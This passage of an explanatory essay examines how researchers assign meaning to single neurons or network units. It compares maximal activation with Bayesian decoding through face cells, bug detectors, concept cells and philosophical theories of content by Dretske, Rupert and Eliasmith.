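# What a Single Unit in a Neural Network Means: Maximal Activation and Decoding

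## What it is to say what a unit stands for

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks often give a meaning to a single *unit*, which is one neuron in a brain or one node in an artificial network. For example, they call a neuron in a monkey's brain a "face cell", or a node in an image-recognition network a "dog detector". A unit's content, or meaning, is what the unit or its response stands for.

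Researchers have two main methods for working out what a unit stands for. They can look for the stimulus that most reliably makes the unit respond, which is called maximal activation, or infer the stimulus from the response, which is called decoding. The two methods often give the same answer. When the answers differ, more recordings from the same unit will not settle what it stands for, because both are correct answers to different questions, and philosophers of neuroscience disagree about which question, if either, is about meaning.

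### From a recording to a label

Face neurons in the macaque are the standard example. Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984), in *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque*, surveyed 151 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region several steps beyond the primary visual cortex. They tested each neuron with slits, edges and bars of light, then with a fixed set of fourteen objects: plastic models of a human head, a hand, an apple, a banana, a flower, a snake and a spider, a furry monkey doll, and six coloured brushes. If a neuron seemed to favour one of these, they added photographs, cutouts and scrambled pictures, and showed the stimuli in random order, each at least five times in each direction of movement. Of the 110 neurons that responded well enough to study, 44 showed no clear preference. Only five of the 151 seemed selective for a particular kind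 of object, two for hands and three for faces.

Suppose an experimenter finds one of those three neurons, sees that it fires strongly to the model head and hardly at all to anything else, and notes that it "represents faces". The recording supports only the narrower claim that, of the objects tested, the head drove this neuron most.

A stimulus that nobody tried might have driven the neuron harder. In an early study of the same region, *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*, Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender moved many of their stimuli by hand while listening to the neuron over a loudspeaker. They added coloured, dark and highly complex stimuli only after several experiments had taught them what worked, so a neuron's apparent preference depended partly on what the researchers had thought of by then. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract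 Cognitive System* quotes a fair reply from the face-cell literature, that several studies looked for another feature that would explain the responses and did not find one. The evidence also no longer comes from only a handful of neurons. *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells* (2006) reports that 97% of the visually responsive neurons were strongly face-selective in one macaque region that brain imaging had identified beforehand.

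Even granting all that, a second gap remains between "faces make this neuron fire", which describes what the neuron does when a face is present, and "this firing means a face", which describes what is present when the neuron fires. To infer the second from the first, the experimenter also needs to know how often faces and other things appear.

### The probabilities

Here *s* stands for a stimulus and *r* for a response. In a brain, *r* is usually the number of spikes (the neuron's electrical pulses) in a time window; in an artificial network, it is the node's activation. The stimulus set is the collection of inputs on which researchers test the unit, together with how often each occurs. A stimulus's base rate, P(s), is how often it occurs, either in the set or in the environment. If an experimenter shows fourteen objects equally often, each has a base rate of 1/14 (about 0.07) in the set,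 however often the animal encounters it elsewhere.

The forward probability, P(r|s), is the probability of a response given a stimulus. An experimenter measures it by presenting a known stimulus many times and counting the responses. Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, argues that nearly all single-electrode work in the cortex has followed this pattern since David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from cats in 1962. Averaging the responses to each stimulus gives the tuning curve, the unit's average response as a function of some property of the stimulus, such as orientation:

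f(s) = Σ_r r · P(r|s)

A unit's preferred stimulus is the one in the set that produces the highest average response. Under maximal activation, this stimulus is the unit's content. If a unit can only fire (1) or stay silent (0), its average response is its probability of firing, so the preferred stimulus is the one that most reliably makes it fire.

The backward probability, P(s|r), is the probability of a stimulus given a response. A decoder is any rule that infers the stimulus from the response, and a common one picks the stimulus with the highest backward probability. *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization* describes a decoder that predicts which of two categories a mouse has just seen from the activity of as few as one neuron. The researchers estimated the spread of responses for each category on 70% of the trials and tested the decoder on the other 30%.

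Both probabilities come out of a third, the joint probability P(s,r) that a stimulus and a response occur together. It equals P(r|s)P(s), and it also equals P(s|r)P(r). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by P(r) gives Bayes' rule:

P(s|r) = P(r|s) · P(s) / P(r), where P(r) = Σ_s P(r|s) · P(s)

The backward probability is the forward probability multiplied by how common the stimulus is and divided by how common the response is. Eliasmith points out that the joint probability fully describes the statistical relation between stimulus and response, but a table of forward probabilities does not. An experimenter's choice of stimuli can determine the backward probability entirely. If the experimenter shows only one stimulus, its base rate is 1, and every response the neuron makes, including silence, indicates that stimulus with certainty.

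Two further quantities measure how much a response changes the odds. Pointwise mutual information concerns one stimulus and one response:

i(s;r) = log₂ [ P(s|r) / P(s) ]

It is positive if the response makes the stimulus more probable than it was, negative if less probable, and zero if the response makes no difference. By Bayes' rule it also equals log₂ [ P(r|s) / P(r) ], so it comes out the same from either direction. Mutual information is its average over all stimuli and responses, each pair weighted by how often it occurs:

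I(S;R) = Σ_s,r P(s,r) · log₂ [ P(s|r) / P(s) ]

Both are measured in bits. A response that identifies which of two equally likely stimuli was shown carries one bit. *Invariant visual object recognition* reports that the firing of a single neuron in the visual areas of the temporal lobe often carries 2 to 3 bits about its most effective stimulus.

The average gives the amount of information but leaves out what the information is about, which matters for meaning. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, points out that one can average how much information two messages carry, but one cannot average the news that a grandmother has had a stroke with the news that a daughter is getting married. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, therefore uses the pointwise quantity ("singular mutual information") to measure what a particular signal contributes.

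### One unit, two answers

Suppose a unit either fires or stays silent, and its world contains only two stimuli. Stimulus A is rare but likely to make the unit fire, while stimulus B is common but unlikely to.

| Stimulus | Base rate | Probability that the unit fires to it | Probability of the stimulus once the unit has fired | Pointwise mutual information with firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.32 | +2.68 bits |
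| B | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.68 | −0.49 bits |

The fourth column is easiest to follow with counts. In a thousand presentations, A appears 50 times and the unit fires to 45 of them (90%), while B appears 950 times and the unit fires to 95 (10%). Of the 140 firings, 32% came from A and 68% from B. Maximal activation therefore gives A as the content, because A is more likely to make the unit fire, and decoding gives B, because B is the more likely cause when the unit fires. With equal base rates, both methods would give A.

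The last column complicates the verdict for B, because firing raises the probability of A more than sixfold, from 0.05 to 0.32, and lowers the probability of B from 0.95 to 0.68. B is still more probable only because it was so common to begin with. Scarantino uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between evidence that leaves a hypothesis highly probable and evidence that makes it more probable than before. People use the word "confirms" for both. Here, firing leaves B probable and makes A more probable. So "what can best be inferred from the response" is ambiguous, and a researcher who decodes by looking for the largest rise in probability will choose A, as one would by maximal activation.

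It is also odd to treat B as the content of this firing because B is the most likely stimulus even when the unit is silent, with a probability of 0.994. A decoder that always picks the most likely stimulus therefore picks B whether or not the unit fires, and could do just as well without the recording. The unit still carries about 0.12 bits of mutual information with the stimulus, out of the 0.29 bits of uncertainty at these base rates.

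### Which value, and which variable

Saying that a unit "represents faces" also conflates two questions. The first is which variable the unit tracks, such as a face's orientation, distance or identity. The second is which value of that variable a particular response indicates, such as an orientation of 45 degrees rather than 50.

Eliasmith illustrates the first question with an experimenter who shows a monkey a face turned 45 degrees from centre and sees a neuron's firing increase. By the usual method, the experimenter records that the neuron represents a face at 45 degrees, because that was the picture on the screen. But lighting and partly hidden features also affect the neuron, and it could well be that firing of this strength is more often a sign of a face at 50 degrees. On the backward reading, the response then represents 50 degrees, and on this trial it is off by five degrees. The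 two readings give different values, but both rest on the assumption that the variable is orientation.

Eliasmith uses the blowfly to answer the second question. H1 is a neuron about four synapses from the fly's photoreceptors, and its firing varies with the horizontal velocity of whatever moves across the visual field. A given spike count indicates a given velocity. H1 tracks velocity over a whole range, so it would be wrong to say that it stands for any one velocity, even the one that makes it fire most. Neurons respond by degrees, more to some inputs and less to similar ones, so Eliasmith dislikes names like "edge detector", which suggest something that is either on or off.

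The peak of a tuning curve can show only which value of a variable a unit stands for, because the experimenter chose the variable before the recording began. To decide which variable the unit stands for, we have to compare variables, for instance by calculating how much mutual information the response has with each of orientation, distance and brightness. Theories that combine the forward and backward directions rely on roughly this kind of comparison.

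Even then a unit may not track one variable all the time. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from face cells in macaques that viewed 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They calculated each cell's preferred axis, the direction in a space of image features along which its firing rises, separately for faces and objects in successive slices of time. For the first 50 to 100 milliseconds the two axes roughly agreed, and both pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, as expected of a cell that separates faces from everything else. At around 100 milliseconds the axis for faces turned round, clearly in 62% of the cells in one face region, and the cells became sensitive to features that distinguish one face from another. The same neuron, responding to the same picture, seems to switch from tracking whether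 there is a face to tracking which face it is, so any label for it needs to specify the time to which it applies.

### Why error matters

Whether a response can be mistaken depends on what it means. If a neuron's firing means that a face is present, then firing at a coffee mug is an error. If it means only that something that makes the neuron fire is present, no firing is ever an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses smoke in a forest to illustrate the kind of meaning that cannot be false. If the smoke means fire, then there is a fire. Thoughts and sentences, however, can be meaningful and false, so a theory that explains the contents of thoughts in terms of neural responses must also explain how thoughts can be false.

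Face cells are a laboratory example of the problem. For *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) recorded from face-selective regions in two macaques while moving large photographs so that different parts of each picture fell on the spot to which the neurons respond. In one of these regions, in both animals, the cells fired to the place where a mask, a basket or a paper bag hid someone's face, though on average later than to a visible face. There was a face behind the bag, so "face here" was still true. But the researchers also edited pictures to show the same object twice, once on top of a body and once elsewhere, and the cells fired more to the copy on the body, even though no face was there. The paper's title describes this as a mistake. Someone else could say that the cells stand for "a face, or whatever sits where a face ought to be", in which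 case the cells made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. More recordings of the same kind will not solve it, because both descriptions fit every spike.

Attempts to do better usually start from Dretske's theory. In a 1981 book, which the *Précis* summarises, Dretske held that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows, raises the probability that it is so from below 1 to exactly 1. In the notation above, this means P(s|r) = 1. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the reading guarantees it.

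Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that a thing is F (probability 0.91) and the information that it is G (0.91), yet not that it is both. Second, information could be lost in transmission. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may leave A below the threshold, even though each step meets it. Third, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. For example, a person who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones does not *know* that it is red.

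Real signals do not meet the condition. Suppes's *Probability and information*, a reply from the same year as the *Précis*, observes that no radiation counter in a complicated experiment is ever 100% efficient, and that it would be absurd to conclude that the experiment conveys no information. Eliasmith makes the same objection about neurons, for which no measured probability of this kind is ever 1. Suppes is also unpersuaded by the first two reasons, because he expects confidence to drop as claims accumulate and copies of copies to degrade. The unit in the table also fails the condition, under which even its silence, at 0.994, would carry no information about B.

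Dretske's defence was that calculations of probability always hold some things fixed, such as the soundness of the gauge's spring, and that one may ignore the bare possibility that these "channel conditions" fail. This helps with broken springs and malicious demons, but Scarantino finds it insufficient. A doorbell is an imperfect sign of a visitor even when its wiring is perfect, because children sometimes ring and run away. Animals' alarm calls and facial expressions are imperfect signs in the same way, and the evidence suggests that neurons are too.

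The second difficulty is explaining error. If a response occurs only when its stimulus is present, it can never misrepresent. Dretske accepted this for information ("false information" is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck) and tried to explain error at a later stage. While a child learns what birds are, some structure in the brain comes to respond to the information that a thing is a bird, and so acquires the role of carrying that information. If an aeroplane later sets the structure off, the structure still means "bird", and the child has a false belief. Fodor objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that learning has no clear end. An aeroplane that sets off the structure after training would presumably have done so during training too, so one might as well say that the child had learned "bird or aeroplane".

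Most later informational theories begin by replacing the demand for certainty with a comparison of probabilities. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, identify that demand as the source of both troubles. Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) holds that a concept stands for the class of things most likely to have caused it, even if something else caused it on a given occasion. This allows for error, which is a response with an unlikely cause.

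That handles occasional mistakes, but it is less clear that it handles frequent ones. Artiga and Sebastián describe a predator that avoids bees and is regularly fooled by droneflies, harmless insects that look like them. If each insect triggers the predator's "bee" state with probability 0.6, and 40% of the insects are bees and 60% are droneflies, then by Bayes' rule the state is wrong 60% of the time and its most likely cause is a dronefly. If the most likely cause fixed the content, the state would mean "dronefly", and a person could change what it means by killing some bees. Robert Rupert at one point seems inclined to accept this kind of result in a similar case about mating, but it is then hard to explain why the predator avoids an insect that its brain has correctly registered as harmless prey.

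## The view that a unit means what drives it most reliably

Maximal activation avoids the odd result about the bees. The forward probability does not depend on a stimulus's base rate, so killing bees does not change how likely the predator's brain is to respond to the next bee. Similarly, if stimulus A became as common as B for the two-stimulus unit in the previous section, the probability of A once the unit had fired would rise from 0.32 to 0.90, but the unit would still fire to A 90% of the time. A unit's preferred stimulus depends on the unit and its connections, so a label that a researcher finds in a laboratory, where every picture appears equally often, should still be right in a forest.

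In practice, many neurons respond less to a stimulus that has just appeared several times, so how common a stimulus is can also affect the forward probability. But it does so by changing the neuron itself, and an experimenter can measure that change. A more serious limit is that two stimuli can tie. Bees and droneflies each trigger the predator's state with probability 0.6, so maximal activation favors neither as the state's meaning, however many bees there are.

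Claims about what drives a unit are also easy to test by intervention. If faces drive a neuron most, it should fire more when experimenters show the animal a face than when they show it anything else, and they can repeat this test many times with the stimuli in random order. In the wild, faces come with bodies, voices and perhaps food, any of which might cause the firing. In the laboratory, experimenters control what appears with the face, so they can rule out these other causes one at a time. They cannot use this method to measure the backward probability in the animal's own environment, because their choice of stimuli changes that probability.

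Most of the labels that neuroscientists use, from "edge detector" to "face cell", come from this kind of work.

### From receptive field to preferred stimulus

The usual procedure begins with the neuron's receptive field, which for a visual neuron is the part of the visual field where light can change its firing. For their 1959 paper on the cat's visual cortex, Hubel and Wiesel shone small spots of light in front of lightly anaesthetised cats and marked where a spot raised or lowered a neuron's firing. These excitatory and inhibitory regions often lay side by side in long strips. Light over the whole field had little effect on the neuron's firing, because the regions' effects cancelled out, but a slit of light that covered only the excitatory strip raised it strongly. When they rotated the slit away from the strip's orientation, it spilled into the neighbouring regions and the response fell.

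*Selectivity and invariance for visual object perception* explains that this sensitivity to orientation sharply distinguishes these neurons from those in the retina and in the relay between the eye and the cortex. Hubel and Wiesel also described "complex" cells, which respond to a bar at a particular orientation but are less sensitive to its exact position.

Once researchers know where to put the stimuli, they choose a fixed set, show each stimulus many times in random order, and count the spikes in a time window after it appears. They average the counts for each stimulus, often after subtracting the neuron's firing rate when nothing is on the screen. They usually name the neuron after the stimulus with the highest average.

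A fixed set of stimuli can miss the feature that drives a neuron most strongly. Hubel later described how he and Wiesel discovered orientation selectivity. They had spent hours showing a neuron black dots on glass slides, with little effect, when it fired hard at the faint shadow of a slide's edge as they pushed the slide into the projector. If they had only shown the dots and averaged the results, they would have described the neuron by whichever dot drove it slightly more than the rest.

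Naming, the last step, can also add more than the recording contains. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recorded from fibres running from a frog's eye to its brain while they used magnets to move small objects around the inside of a hemisphere surrounding the eye. One class of fibre responded best to a small dark object that entered the receptive field, stopped, and then moved about intermittently. Changing the lighting did not affect the response, and a moving picture of grass and flowers produced no response unless a fly-sized object moved against it. The researchers thought they could hardly have described a system for detecting bugs better, and the fibres became known as "bug detectors".

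But the fibres fired at small, dark, moving things even when no bugs were present. Calling such a thing a "bug" relies on a base rate, since most small, dark, moving things around a frog are insects. One of the best-known labels in the early literature therefore depends partly on the backward probability, which maximal activation leaves out.

### Strongest and most reliable

Because most neurons respond by degrees, a neuron's preferred stimulus may not be the one that drives it most reliably. Suppose an experimenter shows a neuron two stimuli ten times each. Stimulus C produces 50 spikes on four trials and none on the other six, an average of 20, while stimulus D produces 12 spikes every time.

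| Stimulus | Average spikes | Median spikes | Trials with at least 5 spikes | Trials with at least 20 spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 | 0 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

C is the preferred stimulus by average response. If five spikes count as a response, D is more reliable, but if a response requires at least 20 spikes, C is more reliable because D never produces that many. "The stimulus that most reliably makes the unit respond" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how many spikes count as a response, and a recording from one neuron does not show how many spikes it takes to drive the next neuron.

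There is a simple condition under which the problem disappears. The average spike count is the sum, over every threshold k, of the probability that the neuron reaches it:

average response to s = Σ_k P(r ≥ k | s), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

A stimulus that is more reliable at every threshold must therefore also produce the higher average response. But a stimulus with the higher average need not be more reliable at every threshold, as the table shows. It is in the Poisson model, the simplest standard model of firing, where spikes occur independently at a fixed rate, because a higher rate makes the neuron more likely to reach any given count. Strength and reliability rank stimuli differently when a neuron responds more erratically to some stimuli than to others, for instance because it fires to them in bursts.

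### Rupert's best test theory

Philosophers have a version of the view that uses only reliability. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, asks what makes a mental term refer to one kind of thing and not another. By a term he means a symbol in the "language of thought", the system of symbols in which, on this theory, thinking takes place. His answer is that a simple term refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. A natural kind is a kind of thing that the sciences recognise, such as bacteria or gold. He measures efficiency by a success rate:

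success rate of kind K for term t = (times Ks have caused t) / (times Ks have caused any mental term at all)

If members of a natural kind K have made someone think of something on 100 occasions, and t was among the thoughts on 45 of them, K's success rate is 0.45. The rate does not have to be high, only clearly higher than that of any other natural kind.

This differs from asking what usually causes the term. Rupert supposes that horses might cause only 5% of a person's "horse" thoughts, because most come from conversation or other thoughts. Yet when a horse makes the person think of anything, "horse" is nearly always among the thoughts, so the success rate is probably above 99%. A cow on a dark night may occasionally cause "horse" too, but cows usually cause "cow", so their success rate for "horse" is low and the thought is a mistake.

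The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a record of an imaginary creature's encounters with three kinds of thing. The last column follows from the same counts:

| Kind | Encounters | Times it caused the term | Success rate | Share of the term's occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| K2 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| K3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

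K1 is the most common cause of the term, but on Rupert's theory the term refers to K2, which causes it every time.

The success rate is similar to a forward probability, except that it counts only what is noticed. For example, if someone passes ten horses, notices one and thinks "horse", the forward probability is 10% and the success rate is 100%.

Efficiency alone would not solve the disjunction problem. Suppose that horses cause "horse" on 99 occasions out of 100, and that cows that look exactly like horses in the dark do so on 10 out of 10. Together they cause it on 109 out of 110, a slightly higher rate than horses alone. The term would then refer to "horses, or cows that look like horses in the dark", and applying it to those cows would no longer be a mistake. One can construct a class like this for any term by adding whatever has fooled the thinker. Rupert's theory excludes such classes,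 and so makes room for error, by allowing a term to refer only to natural kinds.

The restriction also excludes the class of stereotypical tigers, which probably cause "tiger" more efficiently than tigers in general do. The class of mammals includes every tiger, but it has a low success rate for "tiger" because most mammals cause other terms, so no special rule is needed to exclude it.

Rupert makes this restriction mainly because he wants to explain reference in terms that the natural sciences already use, and no science uses the class of horses and misleading cows. He adds that psychology explains more if it assumes that people think about real kinds. He considers the objection that, if psychology's convenience is a good enough reason to exclude awkward classes, we might as well declare that "horse" refers to horses and skip the success rates. He answers that a separate declaration for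 each term would not tell us what all the correct assignments have in common, and that answer seems fair.

The boundary is hard to maintain, though, because a male chimpanzee may well have a mental term for female chimpanzees with oestrus swelling, which are not obviously a natural kind. Rupert suggests that the overlap of two natural kinds could itself count as a natural kind, but admits he is uncomfortable with this because critics could then build counterexamples from well-chosen overlaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a child who has often heard the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but has seen few pigs. The question may trigger the child's mental term "pig" more efficiently than pigs do. If sentences are also a natural kind, the view implies that "pig" refers to the question.

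Ties are another difficulty. When two natural kinds have roughly equal success rates, well above all the others, Rupert accepts that the term refers to both. If bees and droneflies trigger the predator's state equally often when it notices them, the state refers to both, so the predator makes no mistake when it avoids a dronefly.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith had already argued that the kind of reliability an animal needs depends on the consequences of its mistakes. If food is scarce and a wasted attack does little harm, the animal should respond to nearly all its prey, which means a high forward probability. If it might attack a predator, it should respond only when prey is almost certainly present, which means a high backward probability. Rupert tests his theory on a female animal that recognises only one in ten males of her own species. Males of her species can still have the highest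 success rate, at 0.1, so the theory gives the expected answer. He then adds harmless males of another species that trigger her state more often. The theory now picks out males she cannot breed with, which is arguably wrong, and Rupert says only that the right answer is unclear.

Rupert's broader reply is that people rarely act automatically on a single thought, so one cannot assign harms and benefits to individual mental terms. This may protect a theory of human thought, but it helps less with a frog that snaps at small moving things. Rupert doubts that frogs are a good guide to human thought anyway. He intends this part of his theory for a few basic terms, such as the one an infant uses for "object", and leaves open whether early visual signals refer to anything at all. Applying it to single units extends it beyond that purpose, and the restriction to natural kinds would then exclude labels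 that neuroscientists want to keep, such as "a bar at 45 degrees" and "Jennifer Aniston", since neither is a natural kind.

### Concept cells and the claim that single units have meaning

The example of the actress comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), which reports recordings from eight patients with epilepsy. To find where the patients' seizures began, doctors had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory. In a first session, a patient saw roughly 90 pictures of people, landmarks, animals and objects, each six times for one second. In a second session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response.

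They recorded 993 signals, of which 343 came from single neurons and 650 from small groups of neurons that the electrodes could not separate. A signal counted as responding to a picture if its median spike count between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and more than five standard deviations above baseline. Because it uses the median, this criterion tests reliability as well as strength, so stimulus C in the earlier table would fail it despite having the higher average.

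By this criterion, 132 of the signals responded to at least one picture, and on average to only about 3% of them. Of these, 51 passed a test of invariance, which required the firing to separate pictures of one person or thing from all the others better than it separated random groups of pictures. One neuron fired to seven very different photographs of Aniston but not to photographs of other blonde women. Another fired to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

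The written name matters because it shares almost no visual features with a photograph. It is hard to say what the stimuli have in common except that they are all about Halle Berry, so the result helps to identify the variable as well as the value. Not all selective neurons respond to the name as well as the picture. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that, of 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the written name of what the picture showed, and it counts only those 86 as "concept cells".

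Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, takes neurons of this kind as evidence that localist units are common throughout the brain. Psychologists call a unit localist if it has a meaning on its own, whereas in a distributed system only the pattern across many units has a meaning. Roy's examples range from the orientation-sensitive cells of the rabbit's retina to the "place cells" of the hippocampus, which fire when an animal is in a particular location.

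A standard objection is that many of these neurons respond to more than one thing. Roy answers with a 1981 computer model of reading, which has separate units for strokes, letters and words. The unit for the letter T takes part in recognising many words, and each word involves several letter units, yet the letter unit still means T.

The answer works for the model because its designers labelled the units. It is less convincing for a neuron Roy mentions, which fired to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but to no other landmark. The labels "famous tower" and "Pisa or Eiffel" fit the recording equally well. According to Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, researchers often find neurons that respond to more than one concept, and they cannot test any of them on every concept.

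Roy also cites an estimate that 40% of cells in the medial temporal lobe are tuned to explicit concepts. In the 2005 recordings, 39% of the signals that responded to anything were invariant, but these were only 5% of all the signals recorded.

Roy's most striking evidence comes from an experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues (2010). In each patient, the researchers found four neurons, each of which responded to a different picture. They overlaid two of the pictures, for example Aniston and the actor James Brolin, and asked the patient to bring out one of them by thinking about it. A computer adjusted the mixture every tenth of a second according to the neurons' firing. The patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials (69%). Roy considers the firing of the Aniston neuron equivalent to the patient saying "I am thinking about Aniston", whatever the other three neurons stood for.

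However, the computer was a decoder that chose between only two pictures by comparing the firing of different neurons. The experiment is good evidence that a neuron's preferred stimulus can reveal what a person is thinking about when there are very few alternatives, but weaker evidence that the neuron has a meaning independent of those alternatives.

The extreme version of localism is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one person or thing and nothing else. Gross's (2002) history of the idea traces it to Jerzy Konorski, who predicted "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands and places before anyone had recorded them. The name came from a 1969 lecture by Lettvin, one of the researchers who studied the frog. He told a mocking story about a neurosurgeon who cured a patient's troubles with his mother by removing the brain cells that encoded her, and then turned to grandmother cells. Barwich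 (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, treats the grandmother cell as an instructive failure, but Roy (2020), in a commentary on it, denies that the idea failed.

The evidence for units that respond to exactly one thing is weak. In *Cortical coding*, Rolls describes firing rates in the temporal visual cortex and the hippocampus as graded, with a distribution close to exponential. Weak responses are common and stronger ones steadily rarer, so no gap separates the stimuli that a neuron stands for from the rest.

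Kreiman (2016), in *A null model for cortical representations with grandmothers galore*, offers a way to avoid choosing between localist and distributed codes. He proposes a family of simple models, in which visual signals pass through successive stages, as a null model, a first approximation against which to judge the recordings. Every stage contains both local and distributed representations, and the responses of single units are interpretable if one adequately defines what each stage encodes. Roy's letter units fit this well, since they are local for letters and distributed for words. But interpreting a unit then depends largely on that definition, which requires choosing the variable the stage encodes, and the unit's preferred stimulus can supply only a value of that variable.

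### Putting a neuron's preference into words

The labels described so far depended on what researchers thought to try. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, automated both finding a label and testing it. They used recordings from two areas of the macaque brain, the primary visual cortex (V1) and V4, which lies further along the visual pathway. For each area they trained a "digital twin", an artificial network that predicts how strongly each neuron will fire in response to any picture. They kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, 438 in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%).

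The researchers ran 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection through the twins and selected the 15 with the highest predicted response for each neuron. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, used detailed captions of these photographs to write a short description of what drives the neuron. It then turned the description into prompts for an image generator, which made new pictures. The researchers rotated, resized and shifted the new pictures to find the arrangement with the largest effect on the twin. They did the same for the photographs that activated a neuron least.

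In V4, the best new picture drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to the ImageNet photographs. Random photographs, rotated and shifted in the same way, did this for only 8.8%. At the 99th percentile, the figures were 84.4% and zero. In V1, they were 96.1% and 8.1% at the 95th percentile, and 80.6% and 0.7% at the 99th. The V1 descriptions mentioned oriented edges and the spacing of stripes, as expected from Hubel and Wiesel's work. Lad and colleagues count this as a check on the method because they had not supplied any neuroscience, although a large language model's training data presumably includes plenty of it.

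This is a harder test of the forward direction than choosing a label after looking at the best photographs, because the description has to produce new pictures that have the predicted effect. But the twins supplied all the responses, and no monkey saw the new pictures. All the models had also learned from pictures much like those in ImageNet, so their agreement may partly reflect their shared training. Lad and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They point out that random photographs did far worse when shown to the same twins, and that twins of similar design have held up in tests on living animals. Still, they call direct tests with these pictures an essential next step.

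The threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds. Five per cent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, and even one per cent is 12,000. A new picture can reach the threshold and still drive the neuron much less than the 15 photographs the description is based on.

Verbal descriptions also miss some of the differences between neurons. The researchers measured how similar the neurons' responses were to one another, first for the original photographs and then for the generated pictures. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1, where responses depend on exact angles and spacings that ordinary descriptions rarely specify.

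Driving a neuron successfully also does not settle which description of it is correct. According to its description, one V4 neuron responds to a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature. The researchers had told the language model to prefer concrete visual terms, such as a glossy, dark ball with a bright highlight instead of an eye. Most photographs of eyes fit both descriptions, so pictures made from either would probably drive the neuron. An experimenter could distinguish between the two descriptions with pictures of wet black pebbles and of eyes without shine. But even if the pebbles drove the neuron well, we would still not know what is usually in front of a monkey when the neuron fires, because most of the glossy, dark balls with a highlight that a monkey sees may well be eyes.

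## The view that a unit means what can best be inferred from its activity

A monkey looking at a picture learns about it only through its neurons' responses, so it has to infer the stimulus from the response, such as whether something round and shiny is an eye or a wet pebble. Supporters of decoding think that if a response stands for something to the animal, it should stand for what the animal could infer from it. The relevant probability is then P(s|r), the probability of the stimulus given the response.

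On this view, a tuning curve mainly shows how a scientist can produce a response. That is useful for controlling an animal, but Eliasmith points out that a frog's later neurons work in the opposite direction, using the firing in its optic nerve to detect bugs.

### The observer and the animal

Eliasmith first made this argument in his doctoral dissertation, *How Neurons Mean* (2000), and his 2005 paper develops it as a contrast between two perspectives. He defines a perspective as the information available to something that processes information. This doesn't require consciousness, so a brain area or a single neuron can have a perspective too. An animal gets information only through its own sense receptors, while an experimenter can both record from the animal and look at the stimulus. The experimenter takes the observer's perspective when he uses both sources to work out how likely a response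 is given a known stimulus, and the animal's perspective when he uses only the response to work out how likely each stimulus is.

Eliasmith argues that philosophers have mostly adopted the observer's perspective without noticing. W. V. O. Quine imagined people who say "gavagai" when they see a rabbit, and argued that even if they did so every time, we could not tell whether they saw it as a rabbit or as a set of undetached rabbit parts. His example uses the probability of a response given a stimulus. Fodor's account of how people learn concepts uses the same probability, because it relies on psychologists' records of responses to known stimuli. In a 1969 book, Daniel Dennett took the animal's perspective when he wrote that the brain is "blind" to the outside conditions that produce its input. But elsewhere in the book he accepted that fibres in the optic nerve signal moving edges because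 they normally fire only if there is such a pattern on the retina.

Eliasmith objects that Quine and Fodor use the wrong probability, whereas his objection to Dennett and Dretske is that they let an outsider's knowledge determine the content. One could accept either objection and reject the other. Dennett's "fires only if there is an edge" is a claim about what is present when the neuron fires, so it already concerns the backward probability. So does Dretske's theory, which requires P(s|r) to be 1. Eliasmith still counts Dretske as taking an observer's perspective, because only someone with complete knowledge of the stimulus, the channel conditions and the animal's background knowledge could verify that the probability is 1.

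Both complaints apply to Eliasmith's example of the monkey and the face. Eliasmith describes the content inferred from the firing as a hypothesis about the world, namely that there is a face at 50 degrees. That hypothesis can be false, unlike the experimenter's label of 45 degrees, which only repeats what he put on the screen.

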